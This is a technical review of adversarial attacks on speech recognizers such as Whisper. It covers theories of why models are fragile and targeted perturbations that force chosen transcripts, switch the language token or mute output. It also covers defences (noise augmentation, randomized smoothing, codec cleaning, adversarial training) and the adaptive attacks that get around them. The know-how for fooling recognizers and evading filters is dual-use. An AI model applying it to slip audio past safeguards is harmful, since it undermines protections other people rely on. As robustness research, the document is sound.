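According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, much of the sensitivity is learned, because it helps the model. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

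$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if a positive correlation remains after an attacker has changed each input by the most damaging allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, though an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by changing the input slightly. Ordinary training rewards features only for their correlation with the label, so it doesn't favor robust ones. A hypothetical example in speech is a faint high-frequency pattern that accompanies an "s" in recordings from most microphones. People couldn't hear it, but a recognizer could use it.

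To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look completely wrong.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training image, they picked a class at random and computed a faint perturbation that made the classifier choose it.
3. They labelled the perturbed image with that class, so that a photograph of a frog might have the label "truck".
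4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for random guessing. Only the perturbation reliably connected the training images to their labels, so it must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

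In a response to the paper, Gabriel Goh found that traces of ordinary visible features in the perturbations explain a small part of the new classifier's accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which the original class determined the new label, so that, for example, every frog was labeled a truck. A classifier that relied on visible features would learn to call frogs trucks and fail on the ordinary photographs, but the new classifier still got 43.7% of them right.

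Preetum Nakkiran, who also responded to the paper, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other models. A new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are faults of one model. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are enough to make a model vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that initially sceptical researchers replicated the experiments and extended them. The experimental results therefore seem solid, and the remaining disagreement is about what they mean.

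Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that fragile features carry real information about the images. They built datasets that contained mainly robust or mainly fragile features and trained networks on them with four methods, one that used labels and three self-supervised methods that learned from the images alone. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to a network trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods kept 79% of its normal accuracy with robust features and 31% with fragile ones. On a dataset of more varied photographs, the figures were 67% and 13%.

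Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also re-examined a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on a dataset with only robust features produced a fairly robust classifier. That classifier lost much of its robustness under stronger attacks. This weakens the claim that vulnerability comes from the data alone, but it does not undermine the relabelling experiment. A shortcut that works on new photographs still lowers the loss, so ordinary training will learn it.

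Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation, which doesn't require fragile features in the data. They start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then can't all be at right angles to one another, so activating one also activates others slightly. On ordinary inputs, only a few features are active and this interference stays small. An attacker can activate many unrelated features a little, so that their interference adds up on the feature that decides the answer. Under random noise, such small contributions tend to cancel, as the samples' contributions do in the linear case.

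Gorton and Lewis tested whether overlap between features makes a network vulnerable, using toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. The more features a network packed into those units, the more vulnerable it tended to be, and adversarial training made networks pack in fewer. In a real image classifier, the evidence is indirect. A tool that separates a network's internal activity into features worked better on more robust networks, which suggests less overlap. Gorton and Lewis could not change the overlap in a real network directly, so they couldn't test whether reducing it makes the network more robust.

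If Whisper's sensitivity comes from features that predict words across web audio, training on more of that audio encourages a model to learn them. If it comes from crowding, a larger model might be less vulnerable because it has more room, which would fit the better results of Whisper large. But a larger model could also fill that room with more features.

The closest evidence from speech is on whether perturbations transfer between models. If fragile features are properties of the data, recognizers trained on similar data should share them, and a perturbation computed for one should work on others. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) computed perturbations for 85 utterances on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, with a target sentence chosen for each utterance. They then tested the perturbed audio on 12 other recognizers, at an SNR of about 30 dB.

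| Other recognizers | Number | Share of the target's words produced | WER, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, with similar audio | 6 | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, with different audio | 2 | 20% to 22% | 100% |
| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The paper's main table lists a few more models than the six, two and four counted in the text, because three of them were used to compute the perturbations.

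 The comparison above leaves those three out.

Whether perturbations that force a whole target sentence transfer between models depends strongly on how the models were trained. Olivier and colleagues also trained wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch, without the self-supervised stage, and found that targeted perturbations hardly transferred to or from them. They suggest that self-supervised training leads different models to learn overlapping features. If the fragile features came from the data alone, recognizers trained from scratch on the same audiobooks should share them too. The untargeted results fit that explanation better, because the perturbations still caused many errors in the four models without self-supervised training. Both the data and the training method seem to matter in speech, though none of these models was Whisper.

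### Whisper keeps information about the background

The output of Whisper's encoder still contains detailed information about background sound, although people often assume that a noise-tolerant recognizer filters it out. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) left the weights of Whisper large unchanged and trained a single linear layer on its encoder output to identify 50 kinds of everyday sounds in short recordings. Using the output of the last of the encoder's 32 layers, the linear layer identified 87.0% of the sounds correctly, compared with 2% for guessing.

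The sounds became harder to identify in the deeper layers of two other recognizers, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, but remained easy to identify through Whisper's last layer. When the linear layer could use all the layers at once, its accuracy was 90.2% with Whisper, 82.2% with the largest HuBERT and 78.5% with a version of wav2vec 2.0 built for robustness. Whisper was also the most accurate when the researchers mixed the sounds into speech.

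Gong and colleagues infer that Whisper detects the type of background noise and transcribes the speech accordingly. To check this, they compared results for each of the 50 sounds. Whisper generally transcribed speech better over sounds that the linear layer could identify from Whisper's encoder, while sounds that the layer couldn't identify tended to cause many errors. Some identifiable sounds also caused many errors, perhaps because they overlap heavily with speech.

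This correlation is weaker evidence than the encoder result. Sounds that are common in web audio could be easier both to identify and to tolerate, without one causing the other. Finding information in the encoder also doesn't prove that the decoder uses it. Gong and colleagues caution that their results don't count against recognizers that do filter out the background.

If they are right, though, this would help explain why Whisper small gained so much robustness to random noise but so little to attacks. Learning to transcribe speech over music, traffic or chatter doesn't teach a model to handle a perturbation that resembles none of them. An encoder that responds to the background also gives an attacker more ways to change its output. Gong and colleagues didn't attack the model, so both steps are speculation. One could test them by checking whether Whisper models with the same accuracy but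 less background information in the encoder are harder to attack.

### How one wrong token may spread

Whisper's decoder bases each token on the ones before it, so an attack may not have to damage every word. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the decoder gets a word wrong with probability $a$ if the previous word was right, and with probability $q$ if it was wrong. In a long transcript, the share of wrong words approaches

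$$\frac{a}{1 - q + a}$$

If $a$ is 2% and there is no spreading, $q$ is also 2% and the model gets 2% of the words wrong. With the same $a$, that share rises to 3.8% when $q$ is 50% and to 16.7% when $q$ is 90%. These values are illustrative, not measurements of Whisper.

Random noise also causes errors that lead to further errors, so this spreading can't explain the gap between random and optimized noise unless the attack exploits it better. The usual PGD attack isn't designed to do so, because its loss is computed with the correct earlier tokens and doesn't measure whether one error causes others. An attack that took the decoder's own output into account might do more damage.

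The clearest evidence from speech comes from attacks on the control tokens at the start of the transcript. Olivier and Raj attacked only Whisper medium's choice of language, using perturbations at 45 dB and just 30 rounds of PGD. The WER rose above 100% in Armenian and Lithuanian, could reach 75% or more in Czech, Danish and Indonesian, and rose by 16 to 60 points in English and Italian. The attack had no effect when its target was the speaker's actual language, which suggests that the damage comes mainly from the wrong language token rather than the noise itself. Raina and colleagues' muting sound is an even more extreme case, because one premature end token removes the whole transcript.

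Control tokens, however, tell the decoder what to do with everything that follows, so an ordinary wrong word may have much less influence. In their targeted attack, Olivier and Raj found the first token especially hard to change and had to double its weight in the loss. This is consistent with the opening words steering the rest of the transcript, but it doesn't measure how far an error spreads.

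A decoder that looks at earlier words can also repair damage, which may be one reason noise computed on CTC models barely affects Whisper. *Hearing the Unspoken* also points to Whisper's training on transcribed speech and its use of a spectrogram instead of the raw wave, but the experiment can't separate the three explanations. Earlier words may help the decoder correct a word when most of the sound is intact and mislead it when little of the sound is usable. One could test this directly, without an attack, by giving the decoder clean audio, replacing one early word of its transcript with a wrong one, and counting how many later words change.

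## Can tolerance of noise be turned into resistance to attack?

Training a recognizer on noise should give it at least some resistance to attack, because if its decision boundaries were flat, tolerating louder random noise would also mean withstanding larger adversarial perturbations. Experiments confirm this for some recognizers, but the gain is small. Noise helps more when the defender also adds it to each recording before transcribing it, but this makes ordinary transcripts less accurate, and the protection may shrink once the attacker prepares for it.

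### The same recognizer with and without noise in training

Whisper and SpeechBrain's Transformer differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of noise in the training data. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) isolated this effect in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*. They trained four recognizer designs from the SpeechBrain toolkit on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech, each once without augmentation, once with speed changes of up to 5%, and once with speed changes, background noise and echo together.

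Seq2seq 1 and Seq2seq 2 are sequence-to-sequence models that differ in their vocabulary (5,000 and 1,000 word pieces) and in the separate language model that helps choose the words. The other two designs are a Transformer and a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0, which was pretrained on much more audio.

Pizzi and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted white-box attack on 300 recordings for each trained model, with up to 3,000 rounds per recording. The table compares models trained without augmentation with models trained with speed changes, noise and echo. The last two columns show how many decibels the perturbation's peak was below the speech's peak, so a smaller number means the attacker needed louder noise.

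| Model | WER in noise, plain training | WER in noise, augmented | Attack success, plain | Attack success, augmented | Peak gap, plain | Peak gap, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq 1 | 19.5% | 11.5% | 88.3% | 74.0% | 27.2 dB | 23.9 dB |
| Seq2seq 2 | 21.1% | 14.4% | 98.3% | 96.0% | 42.0 dB | 37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% | 18.9% | 100% | 100% | 56.3 dB | 54.9 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 100% | 35.4 dB | 35.4 dB |

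Seq2seq 1 gained the most. The attack's success rate fell by 14 points, which is too much to be chance variation among 300 recordings, and the perturbations had to be about 1.5 times as large in peak amplitude. Speed changes alone left the success rate at 86.0% and didn't improve accuracy in noise, so the noise and echo seem to be responsible for the gain. The attack still nearly always succeeded against Seq2seq 2, but its perturbations had to be about 1.6 times as large.

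The Transformer's result is weak evidence on whether noise tolerance helps against attack, because the augmentation hardly made the model more tolerant of noise. Its WER fell by one point in noise and by slightly more on clean speech. The model was also extremely easy to attack, with the first success coming after about 20 rounds on average.

The wav2vec 2.0 result is more telling because the model's noise tolerance, like Whisper's, comes mostly from a large amount of earlier training. It was by far the most accurate model in noise, even without augmentation, yet every attack on it succeeded.

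Pizzi and colleagues found that noise augmentation made two of the four designs somewhat harder to attack and none much easier. These results don't fully support their conclusion that augmentation improves adversarial robustness across the board and should be routine. The gains of 3 to 4 dB are also small compared with the differences between designs. Without augmentation, Seq2seq 1 and Seq2seq 2 are about equally accurate in noise, but successful attacks on Seq2seq 1 needed perturbations 15 dB louder than those on Seq2seq 2.

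One result also suggests that differences between training runs may explain part of the changes. Training with speed changes alone made the wav2vec 2.0 model 5.8 dB harder to attack, but adding noise and echo removed the entire gain for no obvious reason. Checking this would require training each version several times, because the 300 recordings capture variation between sentences, not between training runs.

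The user can still get a wrong transcript when a targeted attack fails. The demonstration page for a later version of the paper, now titled *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, includes the sentence "they of course must all be altered". The attacker's target was "look at that he held out his hand", and the noise-trained model wrote "look at that he'll be out of it". This counts as a failure for the attacker, even though the transcript shares only the word "be" with the original sentence.

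The averages suggest that such cases are common. Over all 300 attacks on the noise-trained Seq2seq 1, the output's WER against the attacker's target averaged 14.9%. Successful attacks have a WER of 0% by this measure, so the failed ones must average roughly 57%. Many of them evidently still produced much of the target sentence.

The later version adds two black-box attacks, which don't need the model's gradients. The Alzantot attack improves its noise by trial and error with a genetic algorithm, and the Kenansville attack removes weak frequency components from the speech. In two Alzantot samples, the WER is 57% and 58% for the model without augmentation, and 29% and 33% for the one trained with noise and echo. In the two Kenansville samples, it falls from 42% to 17% and from 20% to 10%, though in the first the distortion was also fainter for the noise-trained model.

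Four hand-picked samples can't establish an average. A benefit against the Alzantot attack would be plausible, since noise training should help more when an attack is closer to random noise. The attack finds its noise by trial and error, so the noise points less precisely in the most harmful direction than noise computed from gradients. The noise also has to be louder, and the samples have a segmental SNR of only 12 to 14 dB.

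### When noise tolerance helps the attacker

Some attacks instead start with a recording of a command and distort it until a listener no longer notices the command but the recognizer still transcribes it. A noise-tolerant recognizer lets the attacker distort the recording more.

*ALIF* (2024), which describes an attack of this kind on commercial services, looked for such an effect by mixing white noise and everyday sounds into 200 LibriSpeech sentences and measuring how much the WER of five services rose. Amazon's service was fairly robust to the noise, and Google's was the most vulnerable. After comparing these results with those of its attack, the paper suggests that a more noise-robust service may be easier for the attack to fool. The evidence is weak because it comes from only five services, which differ in many other ways. The mechanism makes sense, though, because an attack that hides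 a command works only if the recognizer can still transcribe distorted speech. The same reasoning doesn't apply to attacks that spoil a transcript, since those need the recognizer to fail.

### Adding noise at the time of transcription

Noise augmentation changes the model and then leaves it to face the attack alone. Randomized smoothing also changes how the defender runs the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, make many copies of the input with different Gaussian noise, and return the class that $f$ chooses most often:

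$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The defender's noise is much larger than the perturbation it guards against. An attacker who adds $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If this shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the votes can't change much.

Suppose $f$ gives the right answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that the most harmful arrangement of errors compatible with this share is a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. In that case, the share of right answers falls from $p$ to

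$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$$

The right answer keeps its majority as long as this is above one half. The smoothed classifier's answer therefore can't change for any perturbation shorter than the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is the same formula as the distance to a flat boundary, but it no longer assumes that the boundary is flat. A flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape. If $f$ is linear, smoothing has no effect, because the smoothed classifier always gives the same answer as $f$. Smoothing can help only where the boundary bends, for example around a small pocket of errors that most noisy copies miss.

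The method needs a recognizer that tolerates noise, because the formula gives a large radius only when the noise is loud and the recognizer still gets a high share of answers right. If $p$ falls to one half, the radius is zero. A recognizer such as Whisper, which handles noise well without special training, is therefore a natural candidate.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Strong guarantees are slow to obtain because each copy requires a full run of the model. To be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 99%, the defender needs 688 copies that all give the right answer.

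On images, smoothing reduces accuracy considerably. Cohen and colleagues smoothed a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a certified radius of 0.5, the classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 49%, and it got 67% of unaltered images right. A radius of 3 required four times as much noise, and guaranteed accuracy fell to 12% and accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. A perturbation of length 1 could, for example, change 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness steps.

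### How much a certificate would cover in speech

Take ten seconds of speech whose samples lie between −1 and 1 and have a root mean square of 0.05. With 160,000 samples, the recording has length $0.05 \times 400 = 20$, so an attack at 40 dB has length 0.2. Now suppose the defender adds noise with $\sigma = 0.02$, which is 8 dB quieter than the speech, and the recognizer makes the same correct choice on 99% of the copies. The certified radius is

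$$0.02 \times 2.33 \approx 0.047$$

The certificate guarantees robustness only to perturbations at least 53 dB below the speech. The attack's perturbation is more than four times too large for that guarantee to apply.

A radius of 0.2 with 99% agreement would require $\sigma = 0.086$, which makes the noise almost 5 dB louder than the speech, far more than even Whisper large can tolerate. Raising the agreement instead doesn't help, because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ would have to be 10, and no feasible number of noisy copies could establish a probability that close to 1.

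Short recordings are easier to certify. At a fixed SNR, an attack's $\ell_2$ norm grows with the square root of the recording's duration, while the certified radius depends only on $\sigma$ and $p$. In this example, the certificate would cover an attack at 40 dB SNR on about half a second of speech, which may be enough for a single spoken command but not for a sentence.

The certified radius is only a lower limit on robustness. A smoothed recognizer may withstand much larger perturbations, but robustness beyond the radius can only be tested with attacks, which give uncertain evidence.

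### Voting on words instead of sentences

These calculations treat the output as one choice among a few classes, but a transcript is a sequence of many words. If a recognizer gets each word right in 90% of noisy copies, independently of the others, it gets a whole 20-word sentence right in only 12% of them. The correct transcript then has no majority, even though each correct word has a large one, so the formula gives no positive radius. A guarantee that the whole transcript stays the same would also be stricter than most users need, since changing a single "a" to "the" would break it.

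A weaker guarantee avoids this problem. Cohen and colleagues point to a more general result from later work, which applies to the average over noisy copies of any score between 0 and 1. One such score is the WER, capped at 100%. If a recording's average WER over the noisy copies is $e$, a perturbation $\delta$ can raise this average to at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(e) + \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$$

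If the average is 10%, this limit is 39% for a perturbation of length $\sigma$ and 76% for one of length $2\sigma$. In the ten-second example, those lengths correspond to SNRs of 60 and 54 dB. An attack at 40 dB has length $10\sigma$, where the limit is practically 100%, so there is no useful guarantee.

Smoothing needs a way to combine many transcripts into one, even when it offers no useful guarantee. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts, so a vote on whole sentences achieves almost nothing. They took the vote word by word instead, using ROVER, a program that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the output of several recognizers. ROVER aligns the transcripts by when each word occurs and picks the most common word at each position.

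Suppose the speaker says "turn the kitchen lights off" and the recognizer transcribes three noisy copies as "turn a kitchen lights off", "turn the chicken lights off" and "turn the kitchen light off". Each transcript has one mistake, but the other two outvote it, so the combined transcript is correct. This works because the mistakes fall on different words. If the noise makes the recognizer get the same word wrong in most copies, the vote keeps the error.

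Olivier and Raj tested several ways of making recognizers usable in Gaussian noise. The table gives their results for DeepSpeech2, an older CTC model, on LibriSpeech's clean test set. The model has a WER of 9.7% without noise.

| Defence | WER with noise of σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Vote on whole sentences, 100 copies | 69% |
| ROVER, 16 copies | 50% |
| Noise filter before recognition | 33% |
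| Noise filter and ROVER, 16 copies | 26% |
| Brief further training on noisy speech | 16% |
| Further training and ROVER, 16 copies | 12% |

Voting helps, but training on noisy speech matters more. The training was a single extra pass over recordings with Gaussian noise of the same strength. The classical filter, which estimates the SNR and removes noise accordingly, worked better than a neural enhancement model, probably because the neural model's training data contained everyday noise rather than Gaussian noise.

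Targeted attacks on their strongest system needed a perturbation ten times larger (20 dB) to get even part of the target sentence into the transcript. This is far more than the 3 to 4 dB that Pizzi and colleagues found with noise augmentation alone, although the models and attacks differ. For untargeted attacks at the same SNR, the defence improved the WER by 30% to 50%.

### Smoothing Whisper

Whisper already has much of the noise tolerance that DeepSpeech2 needed further training to gain. Olivier and Raj later tested smoothing briefly on Whisper's base model (74 million parameters).

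| Whisper base | WER, no attack | WER, PGD at 40 dB | WER, PGD at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

With $\sigma$ = 0.02, the WER under attack falls from 80.4% to 21.4%. This is the clearest sign that natural noise tolerance can help against attacks, even if it offers little protection on its own. Whisper base also has a lower WER in this noise than DeepSpeech2 does after further training and voting (9.6% versus 12%), so training on web audio seems to have substituted for special training on Gaussian noise.

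Smoothing nearly triples the number of errors on clean speech. Whisper tiny, at half the size, gets only 5.8% of the words wrong without smoothing. Whether smoothing is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If all attacks were like the one at 40 dB, smoothing would lower the average WER only if more than about one recording in ten were attacked. A general captioning service is unlikely to be attacked that often, but a filter that people have a motive to evade might be.

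Raising the noise level to $\sigma$ = 0.03 makes the transcripts worse with or without an attack. The 40 dB attack then adds 9 points to the WER instead of 12, but the recognizer starts from a much higher error rate. Olivier and Raj suggest that a larger Whisper model might tolerate the noise better and lose less accuracy for the same protection.

The 21.4% is more trustworthy if the attack was adapted to the defence, but Olivier and Raj don't report whether it was for Whisper. If they computed the perturbations on the undefended model and added the smoothing noise afterwards, the result shows only that noise disrupts perturbations computed without it. A certificate can't settle this, because 40 dB is far outside the range a realistic certificate would cover at this noise level.

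An adaptive attack looks for a perturbation that still works after the defender has added noise. It maximizes the average loss over the noise:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x+\delta+\eta,\,y)\big]$$

In each round, the attacker draws several samples of noise, computes a gradient for each and moves $\delta$ along their average. Each gradient partly reflects the noise sample used to compute it, and averaging removes much of that effect. In their 2021 experiments, Olivier and Raj averaged 16 gradients per round because earlier research on images had shown that randomness can make a weak defence look strong.

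Running the same attack on smoothed Whisper would show how much of the gain remains. Each round would take roughly 16 times as much computation, which would burden a researcher but wouldn't seriously hinder someone who wants to get one recording past a filter.

### Cleaning the recording first

A defender can try to remove a perturbation before the recording reaches the recognizer, instead of covering it with noise. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested this with neural codecs, networks that compress sound and then reconstruct it.

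A codec's encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers. The codec replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a fixed set of such lists. It then uses a second codebook to approximate the remaining error, a third for the error after that, and so on. With only a few codebooks, the codec loses fine detail, which may include the perturbation but also parts of the speech. Adding codebooks preserves more of both.

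The table shows results for Whisper base with three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) and two conventional ones (MP3 and Opus). $\epsilon$ is the most the attacker may change any sample, in recordings with a peak of 1. In the middle column, the attacker ignores the codec. In the last column, the attacker takes it into account with a standard method and may change each sample five times as much. The first row has no codec, so it shows ordinary PGD at both limits.

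| Cleaning step | WER, attack ignores codec, ε = 0.001 | WER, standard adaptive attack, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% |

Neural codecs work well against an attacker who doesn't expect them. They bring the WER down from 38.5% to about 10%, compared with 5.3% on clean speech without a codec. MP3 and Opus remove less of the damage and distort the speech more. For wav2vec 2.0, which this attack hurts much less, they raise the WER from 10.1% to about 17%.

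The attack in the last column should do more damage, because the attacker knows about the codec and can make larger changes, but it did less damage against all three neural codecs. The attack probably failed to find good perturbations.

The difficulty arises because the codec picks the nearest codebook entry. A tiny change to the sound usually doesn't change which entry it picks, so the gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere. The standard workaround runs the codec normally but computes the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged. This is a poor approximation when the codec rebuilds the sound from a limited set of entries. Prescott and colleagues found that the attack only modestly raised the loss it was supposed to maximize, even with larger limits.

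They then built an attack that follows the codec more closely. During the search, it replaces the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries. If $r$ is the list to be encoded and $e_j$ are the codebook's entries, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert r-e_k\rVert_2^2/\tau)}$$

These weights change smoothly with the sound, so they provide a usable gradient. The attack gradually lowers $\tau$, which shifts the weight towards the nearest entry and makes the average behave more like the real codec. For the final test, Prescott and colleagues passed the perturbed recording through the unmodified codec.

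This attack did substantially more damage than the one that ignored the codec, especially to codecs with few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had seemed best against the weaker attack because it removed much of the perturbation while keeping most of the speech. That advantage largely disappeared under the stronger attack, so a defender who used the weaker one to choose the number of codebooks would have tuned the system to a weak attacker.

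Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for $\tau$ and didn't search for the worst case, so a more careful attacker might do still better. They also tested only the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, with untargeted attacks on LibriSpeech. The very low error rates under the standard adaptive attack are not evidence of robustness, but the results don't prove that codecs are useless as a defence.

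Diffusion models can combine cleaning with smoothing. They learn to remove Gaussian noise in many small steps, so a defender can add enough noise to cover the perturbation and then use the model to reconstruct clean speech. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, so the defender can treat the diffusion model and the recognizer as a single system and certify a vote over many noisy copies, though not the result of cleaning just one.

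Without a certificate, diffusion cleaning needs the same scrutiny as codecs. Calculating an exact gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of computation, and an attack that approximates the gradient may fail even if the defence is weak. The cleaning model is also a neural network that an attacker can target directly, as Schwarzer and colleagues did with speech denoisers.

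## Does training on adversarial examples close the gap, and at what cost?

Noise augmentation and smoothing prepare a recognizer for attacks only indirectly. Adversarial training generates attacks on the model during training and teaches it to transcribe the attacked recordings correctly. On Whisper, this removes much of the damage from attacks that add noise, but an attacker with the defended model's weights can still make it get more than half the words wrong. An attack that rebuilds the recording instead of adding noise does almost as much damage as before. Adversarial training takes about seven times as long as ordinary training and usually reduces accuracy on clean speech somewhat.

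### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss instead:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so training alternates between the two parts.

1. Take a batch of recordings and run a few rounds of PGD on the current model to find a damaging perturbation for each one.
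2. Hold those perturbations fixed and change the weights to lower the loss on the attacked recordings, usually together with the clean ones.
3. Compute fresh perturbations for the next batch, because the weights have changed.

A first-order approximation, which Nafez and colleagues use in their analysis, shows what this does to the model. For a small limit $\epsilon$ on the $p$-norm of the perturbation,

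$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,y) \approx L_\theta(x,y) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L_\theta(x,y)\rVert_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

The second term penalizes the model's sensitivity to its input in the direction where that sensitivity is greatest. Random noise adds no such penalty, because its first-order effect on the loss, $\nabla_x L \cdot n$, averages to zero. Noise augmentation therefore penalizes only the curvature of the loss, which helps explain why Pizzi and colleagues gained so few decibels from it.

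The penalty is slow to compute because every round of PGD needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and Nafez and colleagues use ten rounds per batch. On one consumer GPU, fine-tuning Whisper medium on 30 hours of Polish took them 0.42 hours per epoch with ordinary training and 2.91 hours with adversarial training, 6.9 times as long. For a wav2vec 2.0 model, adversarial training took 7.1 times as long.

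This takes little compute for 30 hours of speech. At the same ratio, adversarial training from scratch on Whisper's full dataset would take about as much compute as training Whisper seven times. Nafez and colleagues start from OpenAI's finished weights and train briefly on a small dataset, so their results don't show what adversarial training on the full dataset would achieve.

### Whisper small against attacks on its old weights

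*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests adversarially trained versions of Whisper small on 999 LibriSpeech recordings. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for the standard version of this training.

| Attack | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% |
| Muting sound before the speech | 99.5% | 6.1% |
| PGD with momentum | 77.7% | 16.2% |
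| PGD with momentum and variance tuning | 78.8% | 30.3% |

Adversarial training reduces the word error rate under PGD attack from 61.1% to 8.7%, but increases errors on clean speech by about a fifth. Three other variants of adversarial training gave similar results. The problem would be close to solved if these were white-box attacks, but they were not.

The attacks were white-box only against the undefended model. Every perturbation was computed on the public Whisper small, and the same audio was then played to the defended versions, so the right-hand column measures resistance to transferred attacks. Wong and Shen found that a muting sound computed for one Whisper model doesn't mute another, so the 6.1% shows that the old sound no longer works on the new weights. An attacker with those weights could look for a new sound.

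The last two rows also suggest that the defended model has more weaknesses than plain PGD reveals. Momentum averages the gradient over successive rounds, and variance tuning adjusts it using gradients at nearby points. Both make a perturbation depend less on the details of one model, and the defence looks worse against perturbations that transfer better.

Any fine-tuning changes the weights, and that alone may account for part of the improvement. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium on ordinary Polish speech, with no defence, the WER under attacks computed on the public model fell from 118.1% to 86.7%. The comparison on Whisper small has no such control. The results on clean speech also need a control, because the defended models had extra training on the kind of speech used in the test. In the paper's Chinese experiment, the defended model had a lower character error rate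 on clean speech than the undefended one (5.5% compared with 6.3%), probably because it had been fine-tuned on more Chinese speech.

### When the attacker has the new weights

Nafez and colleagues ran the white-box test on Whisper medium. They gave the attack each defended model's gradients and allowed noise up to 27 dB.

| Training on Polish speech | Clean WER | WER, attack on the public model | WER, white-box attack |
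|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | not tested |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| Training on attacks computed on the public model | 11.0% | 22.4% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 57.5% |

After standard adversarial training, Whisper still has a word error rate (WER) of 57% under the white-box attack. An attacker with the ordinarily fine-tuned model's weights should do at least as well as one without them, so that model's white-box WER is probably 87% or more. Adversarial training is therefore a real improvement, but the transcript remains useless. The training also increases errors on clean speech by about a third. The Portuguese results are nearly the same, with a white-box WER of 57.8%.

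These figures come from a single attack with 50 rounds, so the worst case may be higher. The white-box test covers only one noise level, and the defence should do better against fainter noise. Nafez and colleagues trained each model only once, so the half-point difference between standard adversarial training and TransferBreaker could be due to chance.

Training on attacks computed on the public model suits a company that keeps its own version of Whisper secret, because those are the attacks it expects. Compared with standard adversarial training, this roughly halves the WER under transferred attacks, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. But if the attacker has the private weights, the same model performs worst of the three defended models.

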